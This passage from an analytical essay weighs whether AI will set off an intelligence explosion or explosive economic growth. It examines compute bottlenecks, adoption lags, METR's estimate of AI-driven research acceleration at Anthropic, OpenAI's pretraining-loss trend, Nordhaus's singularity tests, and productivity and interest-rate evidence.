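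How serious this is depends again on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, this time between research labour and computing. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, they can't, and the software loop stalls unless companies keep adding computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

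Their method relies on changes in relative prices. When computing becomes cheaper compared with researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace one with the other will spend a larger share of its budget on computing, while a company that needs both will spend a smaller share. But the companies were also building ever larger models. If testing an idea for a larger model takes a larger experiment, a company might buy more computers because it needs them, even if they don't replace any researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

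Some evidence suggests that better software depends on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues report findings that training methods have recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. If companies stopped adding computers, they might get only the slower improvement, and eventually none. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. A million AI researchers with a fixed supply of computers would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit that supply.

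OpenAI's choices suggest that AI labour is worth something even when computing is scarce. Over six months in 2026, it increased the share of its research computing used to run coding models by a factor of 100, leaving less for everything else, although that share may have been tiny at first. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill reviewed possible shortages of data, computing and experiments and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them.

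A cheap way to learn more would be to ask research managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a better but more expensive test, in which a company would randomly vary how many researchers and computers each team gets.

### Trials, power and the physical world

*The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, by Körding and Marinescu, argues that each increase in intelligence helps less with a given task, until the remaining limits are physical. They call this intelligence saturation. For example, an infinitely intelligent baseball player would still miss some balls because they are out of reach or too fast. Körding and Marinescu divide the economy into work that people can do entirely with information and work that requires bodies and equipment. Nearly everything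 needs both, so the physical work limits how much can be gained from rapid progress in the information work.

A more intelligent AI could design a better drug or a better trial, but doctors would still have to wait to see how patients fared. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and in September 2026 announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

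Long trials delay new drugs but don't by themselves reduce how many arrive each year. If AI found ten times as many good drugs from 2035 onwards and trials took four years, patients could have ten times as many new drugs from 2039. That would require ten times as many trials, with enough doctors, factories and willing patients. Long trials slow progress more when each discovery builds on the results of the last trial, because medicine can then advance only one step every four years. Ord showed that a loop with rounds of fixed length can still speed up, but it never reaches a singularity in the strict sense.

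Electricity matters more directly to AI. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres will roughly double their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, under governments' stated policies. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding back construction. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support.

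That projection is hard to reconcile with recent growth in computing. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Five years of growth at that rate would multiply capacity almost 400-fold. Even if AI took a large enough share of data centre electricity for its own use to grow tenfold, chips would have to do about 40 times as much computing per unit of electricity by 2030. Either companies will find far more power than the agency expects, or the growth of computing will slow before 2030.

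The agency's figures describe temporary delays, though. Companies can build their own power stations, and a seven-year wait for a grid connection is a serious obstacle in 2028 but will matter little by 2045. Robots that could build power lines and chip factories would shorten the delays further, which is why the production loop matters so much for the later decades.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that people may take decades to make good use of AI. They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control.

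Narayanan set out the argument in four stages in a July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Developers improve AI's abilities, companies turn those abilities into products, early users learn how to work with them, and then whole organisations change how they operate. He said the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in programming.

His main example is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. They gained much more once they realised they could put power wherever they needed it and arrange the building around an assembly line. Working this out, along with new ways of training and hiring people, took 40 years.

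Narayanan's position has changed little as AI has improved. In Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he again expected the effects to take decades. When Anthropic published a chart of Claude's growing role in its research, Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of an intelligence explosion. Even if AI does every task that somebody can specify, he expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. But he said in the keynote that his framework holds "unless and until" AI improves itself without people in the process.

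The people who build AI are a large exception, because they adopt it almost at once. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to hold back the software loop directly. It matters more for the loops that need money, since AI companies need revenue from customers to pay for chips and power stations.

New companies could also move faster than old ones, because a firm that starts with AI doesn't have to rebuild as a factory owner in 1900 did. Noahpinion cites research on electric power and computerised machines, which found that a business's productivity rises quickly once the technology becomes worth adopting. The economy as a whole takes much longer partly because businesses reach that point at different times.

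Narayanan expects people to have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now", which would be the 2040s. His view therefore counts strongly against the claim that AI will transform the economy by 2030, but much less against an acceleration after 2035. American productivity growth was fastest between 1920 and 1970, decades after the first power stations opened.

### Slowing down on purpose

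Companies and governments could also choose to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI do what people intend). It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

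When one company postponed one training run by six weeks, its smaller-scale research continued, so the postponement delayed progress by less than a tenth of that time. A slowdown that covered every company and all of their research would delay progress far more, but it would need agreement between rivals or a government that could enforce it.

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, doubts that even a widespread slowdown would achieve much. He calculates that if AI companies halved their pace, an intelligence explosion due in 2032 would come in 2037. The delay would be longer for a later explosion, because halving the pace doubles the time left. One due in 2045 would move to about 2064. Smith thinks governments could slow AI if they were frightened enough, but not stop it. He quotes Vinge's argument that any country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got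 them first.

Local opposition may do more to slow progress than deliberate policy does. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments can block a power station or a chip factory much more easily than a better algorithm, so political resistance is likely to slow the chip and production loops more than the software loop.

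### Ceilings and delays

| Brake | Effect on the final level | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak links | A ceiling for as long as people must do some essential work | Most of the gains come late |
| Diminishing returns | No ceiling by themselves | Each further gain takes longer |
| Computers for experiments | A ceiling on AI software if $\sigma$ is below 1 and the supply of computers stops growing | A delay if the supply keeps growing |
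| Clinical trials | None, if there are enough trials | Years for each round |
| Electricity grids | None within reach | Years |
| Slow adoption | None | Decades, with slower growth at the peak |
| Deliberate slowing | A ceiling only if it is worldwide and permanent | Days to decades |

Most of these obstacles delay an acceleration without ruling it out. A delay of ten or fifteen years would move its start from the early 2030s into the 2040s. Weak links are the most likely to keep growth ordinary until 2060, because a few essential jobs that machines can't do, or that people won't let them do, would be enough, even without an agreement between governments or a physical limit.

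Physical limits eventually cap growth, and explosive growth would reach them within decades. New Things Under the Sun estimates that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries perhaps a thousand times as much energy as people now use. Energy use would take more than 230 years to grow a thousandfold at 3% a year, but only 26 years at 30%. If the true ratio is ten thousand, growth at 30% would take less than nine more years to reach the limit. Economic growth of 30% a year starting in 2035 could therefore last until roughly the 2060s, unless people learned to produce far more from each unit of energy or moved much of industry into space.

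## Is AI development already accelerating?

AI development has probably sped up. The best available estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, mainly because its researchers use AI. It is much less clear whether the pace will keep rising. If it doubled only once, the nine years to the end of 2035 would contain about 18 years of AI progress at the old pace. If it doubled every year, they would contain about 2,000 years of progress, so something would have to slow it long before then.

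### METR's study of Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led many forecasters to expect faster progress. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. They also saw test scores for unreleased models and internal records of how efficient training had become.

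METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate, which also draws on the interviews and other data, is an about twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

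A company can get better models by spending more on training, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the effects of these causes add up, Anthropic without AI would now be working at 1.2 times its old pace, rather than 2 times, so AI would be making its research about 1.7 times as fast.

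Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. METR also saw no evidence of serious shortages of data, computing power or new algorithms that could halt progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about particular shortages several times during the study and isn't confident in that finding.

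### Weak points in the estimate

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published study, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That motive is reasonable, but it leaves readers unable to check the 80% guess or the reported absence of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations.

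The index scores are easier to check, because METR could publish a graph of them. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that the scores also fit well with a sudden jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's own figure ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the data. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

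Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes two further problems that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much AI has improved in general. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace now look like an acceleration. But the estimate could be too low if AI is about to take over more of the research.

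Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement between the two organisations adds only a little confidence, since both used Anthropic's data.

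Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains in informal polls. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and speeding up each person's own tasks 12-fold doesn't speed up the company 12-fold. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

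Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter test of such claims. If AI really makes staff four times as productive, the company should be just as happy to lose all its AI tools and have every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely, and a twelvefold gain would be even harder to believe.

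Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributed per day by the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) worked out how much faster coding might have become to produce such a rise. If extra code is a poor substitute for other research work, with an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ below about 0.5, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast, and researchers spent much of the time they saved on other things. If extra code is valuable in itself, a much smaller speed-up could produce the same rise.

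### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data also show a break in 2026, on a measure that involves no exams or coding tasks. Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in an enormous collection of text. Later, mostly through reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage only:

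$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every correct token 100% would have a loss of zero.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. The table converts some of these losses into the geometric average probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

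| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to this record, leaving out an unreleased model. The fitted loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

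Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing, suggest the opposite. In these formulas, each tenfold increase in computing removes a fixed share of the loss that a better model could avoid. If the share is 20% and the avoidable loss starts at 0.5, the first tenfold increase removes 0.10, the next 0.08 and the one after that 0.064. Steady growth in computing therefore brings ever smaller improvements.

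But the figure of seven is high largely because loss had stalled for a long time. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the whole record, from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, it fell by roughly 0.06 a year. The pace since February is less than three times that.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the pattern without assuming that AI sped up the research. In this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computers it had bought in the meantime. OpenAI similarly credits the 2026 decline mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design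 of the newest models. The decline is therefore good evidence that pretraining has improved quickly this year, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement.

Part of the pattern may also be an artifact of how loss was measured. Mowshowitz reports that Ord worries about this, and that others have asked whether OpenAI corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so switching to them raises the loss per token even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, some of the stall after GPT-4 might not be real, and the later acceleration would look larger than it was.

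Even with an accurate loss curve, it is hard to predict a model's abilities. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming while their loss barely changed, because the gains came from later training and from letting models reason before they answer. OpenAI then upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which suddenly began solving open problems. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand that this would happen at that loss. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, a small fall in loss might mean a large gain in ability.

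Loss is still useful for comparing one pretrained model with the next. On 4 December Anthropic released its own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says researchers use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that loss doesn't measure anything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

### How much AI can do alone

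OpenAI's models are still reliable without help only on research tasks that would take a person up to about 15 minutes. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task they can do reliably grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The exact share is doubtful because Claude completed none of that work alone and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. But the increase is so large that Claude's share would still have grown even if the estimate were far off.

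These figures are compatible with METR's estimate. By the weak-links formula, if Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI must also help with the work that people lead. It can do this through many short tasks that a researcher assigns and reviews, such as writing a test or checking a result. But as long as people must assign and review these tasks, their time limits how much faster the research can go.

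### One doubling or many?

A better tool can speed up research once without making it keep accelerating. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and later models help no more than that, progress will continue at twice the old speed. For the speed to keep rising, each generation of models has to help more than the last, and the extra help has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. A single year of fast progress is consistent with either a one-time increase or continuing acceleration.

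The recent acceleration may be a one-time doubling. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. AI assistants were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's may reflect its later adoption of the same kind of training. Epoch AI found that the industry's best scores have also risen about 90% faster since April 2024.

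METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully refute this argument, because a company could move computing from pretraining into reasoning training without increasing the total any faster. METR saw data on each kind of training and still concluded that AI caused most of the current speed-up, which supports its view, but outsiders can't check the data. OpenAI's scores offer a better test. OpenAI also uses strong AI models in its work, so its scores should break upwards a second time if AI assistance speeds up research, but not if reasoning training explains both breaks so far.

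Anthropic's 2027 scores can be used to test directly whether progress is still accelerating. Its index has been gaining about 29 points a year on METR's trend line, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. The table shows how many points the index would gain after October 2026 if the old pace returned, the doubled pace continued, or the pace kept doubling every year.

| Date | Old pace returns | Doubled pace continues | Pace doubles every year |
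|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| April 2027 | 8 | 15 | 24 |
| July 2027 | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| October 2027 | 15 | 29 | 58 |

The early readings won't do much to distinguish a constant pace from one that is still doubling. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 means the present pace could be anywhere from about 23 to 43 points a year. By April, a constant pace could produce a gain of 21 points, close to the 24 expected if the pace is still doubling. By October the difference would be much larger, with a gain of 43 points or less at a constant pace and 58 if the pace is doubling. A slower acceleration, with the pace doubling every three years, would take longer to detect.

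Fitting the curves before new scores arrive would make the test fairer. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI compared straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. Three of its four measures of AI ability had accelerated. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which came from a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Researchers could fit the same curves to scores up to October 2026 and publish the predictions now. They should use several measures, because models already score close to the maximum on some tests and an index can flatten when its tests become too easy.

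Pretraining loss is a separate measure of progress. At the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would need a little over five months to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.69, compared with about three years at the earlier pace. If OpenAI was using up a backlog of research, the loss should fall much more slowly once the backlog is gone. If the loss kept falling at 0.156 a year, that would show that the faster pace had lasted, but only a steeper fall would show that the pace was still increasing.

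The most informative change would be AI finishing more work without people. If OpenAI's figure rose from 15 minutes to several hours, or Claude began completing a growing share of Anthropic's research alone, human attention would no longer limit the speed of AI development in the same way. If AI led more of the work but people still had to check every step, a lasting but limited speed-up would be more likely.

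Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run until January, which will hold back its scores in early 2027 no matter how productive its researchers are. Slow progress in the first half of 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against continuing acceleration.

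## Does the economy show signs of a coming break?

Economic statistics don't yet show the kind of break that an AI-driven explosion would cause. American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but no faster than during the computer boom around 2000. Investment in AI has soared because companies expect it to pay off, but they could be wrong.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), first circulated as a draft in 2015, the Yale economist William Nordhaus made the best-known attempt to turn the question into measurements. He took the idea of a singularity from computer scientists, who mostly argued from the speed of chips. He objected that a product affects overall growth only in proportion to what people spend on it, however fast it improves.

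### Nordhaus's model

The economy in Nordhaus's model makes one product from two inputs. One is labour, which also stands in for everything else that grows slowly. The other is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves every year and which the economy can build more of. Output is

$$Y = F(AK, L)$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, $A$ is its quality and $L$ is labour. As with weak links, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, this time between capital and labour. Growth explodes only if $\sigma$ is above 1, so that machines can replace workers instead of just helping them. Nordhaus's 2017 draft illustrates the difference with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit altogether.

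The growth rate of output is

$$g_Y = \alpha(g_A + g_K) + (1-\alpha)g_L$$

where each $g$ is a growth rate and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. With $\sigma$ above 1, $\alpha$ rises towards 1 and the slow growth of labour drops out of the formula. Each machine then produces more every year because its quality keeps improving. The economy reinvests a fixed share of that output in more machines, so the capital stock grows faster every year too.

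Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, a $\sigma$ of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth was too fast to fit on his chart. Wages were also rising by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of total income was shrinking toward zero.

The explosion takes so long because a $\sigma$ of 1.25 is only slightly above 1. At that value, doubling effective capital per worker ($AK/L$) raises the ratio of capital's income to labour's by just 15%. Raising capital's share of income from 40% to 80% requires a sixfold increase in that ratio, and therefore nearly 8,000 times as much effective capital per worker.

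Growth in this model never becomes infinite, because its rate eventually rises by only about 10% a year. Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as the singularity.

Nordhaus's model also leaves out AI that improves AI. Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the first draft of Nordhaus's paper, that the economy in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus's tests therefore check whether machines are replacing workers across the economy, and they could all come out negative during an intelligence explosion at AI companies.

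### The six tests

Summaries of the paper count its tests differently because Nordhaus revised it several times. Hanson, for instance, treated the elasticity of substitution as an extra on top of six other predictions. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists six tests from the published article, including the elasticity. The 2017 draft has the same six, with these results for the United States:

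| Measure | Expected before a break | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Far below its 1950s peak | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
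| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising slowly | Weakly positive |
| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | Rising | No broad sign of it outside information technology | Negative |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus estimated when each trend would reach the level at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. Capital's share would reach that level in 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital's share would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The published introduction calls this conclusion tentative and says the tests could give early warning.

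He also checked whether consumers might accelerate growth by shifting their spending towards products whose prices fall fastest. In American data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929, consumers tended to spend a slightly smaller share on those products, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The date is the weakest part of Nordhaus's conclusion, because extending a trend from before 2015 assumes that computers will keep replacing workers only as fast as spreadsheets and industrial robots did. An AI system that could do most jobs would raise the elasticity, which he had to treat as fixed.

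### Productivity in 2026

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that a take-off in productivity driven by AI was finally visible. He calculated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He attributed the growth to businesses starting to benefit from years of investment in AI.

Official figures since then are less encouraging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts growth in output per hour at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Growth has been respectable but has slowed over the period in which AI improved most. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% a year since the end of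 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The 3.6% in its headline is one quarter's growth converted to a yearly rate, and such rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

Even the improvement in productivity since 2019 may have little to do with technology. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that output had grown at about its earlier pace through 2025 while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Firms that kept too many staff through a downturn and then let them go would produce the same pattern. Growth in capital also slowed, though firms replacing workers with machines would normally need more machines.

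People also used generative AI in only 5.7% of work hours by mid-2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist. If they had got twice as much done in those hours, overall output per hour would have risen by about 6% over several years.

Official statistics leave out the value of free chatbots, but that value is too small to conceal explosive growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the benefit to American consumers, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year, or roughly half a per cent of American output. Counting it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth over the three years or so since ChatGPT appeared.

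### Capital's share of income

Labour received 53.0% of output in the American business sector outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The remaining 47% is capital's share, which Nordhaus defines broadly as all income other than pay. At the pace he measured, that share would reach 80% in the late 2090s, almost the same date as this test gave a decade ago. To reach 80% by 2060, it would have to rise by about one percentage point a year, roughly twice as fast.

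Capital's share of income has been growing since long before modern AI, and Nordhaus warned that part of the increase might come from housing or errors in the data. Employment by age may be better evidence of whether AI is replacing workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks it using payroll records from 25,000 firms. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI but grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline among young workers. One study the lab cites attributes a similar decline in junior hiring to remote work.

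The lab has also redone Nordhaus's tests as a monthly tracker of 12 indicators. The tracker compares each indicator's actual value with simulations of how it would have varied if it had stayed near its 2010 level. A value higher than at least 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one higher than at least 95% counts as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral.

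Six of the 12 indicators pass the mild threshold, whereas two or three would pass by chance if the indicators were independent and had no trend. But the lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising before 2019. The growth rates of output, labour productivity and total factor productivity are all neutral, and the lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

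Two of the neutral indicators help track the production loop, in which machines build more machines. For both, the lab calculates the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital, rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. If capital's share were 100%, machines would be making the product without any human labour, from the mine to the shop. The share for electronics is flat or slightly down, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

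### Cheaper computing, larger investment

Computing easily meets Nordhaus's assumption of 10% improvement a year. By his estimate, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. For AI, *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) tracked the prices of leading models from March 2023 to March 2026. The price per token fell by about 24.5% a year, or by 38.5% after adjusting for the models' rising scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The adjusted figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 56%, because it rests on only 19 models. It also depends on the index's arbitrary scale, because the adjustment treats a model that scores 10% higher as 10% more useful.

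In Nordhaus's model, falling computing prices accelerate growth toward an explosion only if people buy so much more computing that they spend a larger share of their money on it.

Capital spending by large technology companies has increased. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made $155 billion of capital investments in 2022. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the total for 2025 at $380 billion, with forecasts of roughly double that in 2026. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by the five companies as of late October 2026, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

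Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their investment. They calculate that the investment makes sense if the companies expect a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Such a boom would raise total output by only about 5% if the sector made up a constant 5% of the economy.

Most of this money comes from companies that sell AI, and their customers still spend far less. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI software and services earned $72 billion worldwide in 2025, while sales of AI chips reached about $180 billion. The chips will last several years, which makes the gap less surprising, but much of the boom is still a bet on future demand. According to the Stanford lab, computers and related machines have only regained the share of American business equipment that they had in the early 2000s.

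Some of the spread of AI is hard to see in these accounts. When a hospital rents an AI system through the cloud, statisticians usually record an everyday expense for the hospital and an investment for the cloud company. Bontadini and colleagues show that this makes AI look more concentrated in the technology industry than it is, though the distortion roughly cancels out in national totals.

### The interest-rate test

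Interest rates might reveal an acceleration before it happens, because they depend on what people expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish reason that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would have to offer both groups a very high return. A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

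$$r = \rho + \gamma g + m$$

Here $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the yearly growth they expect in their spending, $\gamma$ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and $m$ is the yearly chance of extinction. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, while expected growth of 30% gives 31%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction adds ten percentage points.

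Actual rates are nowhere near that. In late October 2026 the Federal Reserve kept its overnight rate at 3.75% to 4%, before adjusting for inflation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *إنتاجية العاملين في الولايات المتحدة تقفز 3.6 % خلال الربع الثالث*. The test requires a long-term rate, so the Stanford lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds. It calls that yield elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. The lab rated this indicator neutral in an earlier version of the tracker and mild by July.

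So investors as a group are not confident that explosive growth or extinction will come within ten years, but they could still think it fairly likely. If investors saw a 20% chance that growth would jump to 30% immediately and stay there for a decade, then by the same reasoning the ten-year rate would rise by only about two percentage points, because the bond would keep its normal value in the other 80% of cases. If the jump came only in the last two years of the decade, the rate would rise by 0.8 points. An explosion in the 2040s would have no direct effect on the ten-year rate, because today's ten-year bonds mature in 2036. A 30-year bond covers that period, but a 20% chance of extinction before it matures would add only about three-quarters of a point to its rate.

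Changes that small are easy to confuse with ordinary ones. In November 2026, the war with Iran was pushing up prices, and economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can also push real rates up, whether or not the AI boom succeeds. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates. Investors who expect an explosion also have little incentive to bet on it, because by the time they could collect, they would either be dead or already be rich without the bet.

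Nordhaus predicted the opposite, that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. That seems inconsistent with his model, in which each unit of capital produces more and more output and should therefore earn a higher return. The Stanford lab also expects rates to rise.

### What happened to programmers' output

AI should affect output first in programming, and two 2026 studies measured its effect there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them than before, which is some evidence that quality held up. But the firm had made the number of changes a target, and developers can meet such a target partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

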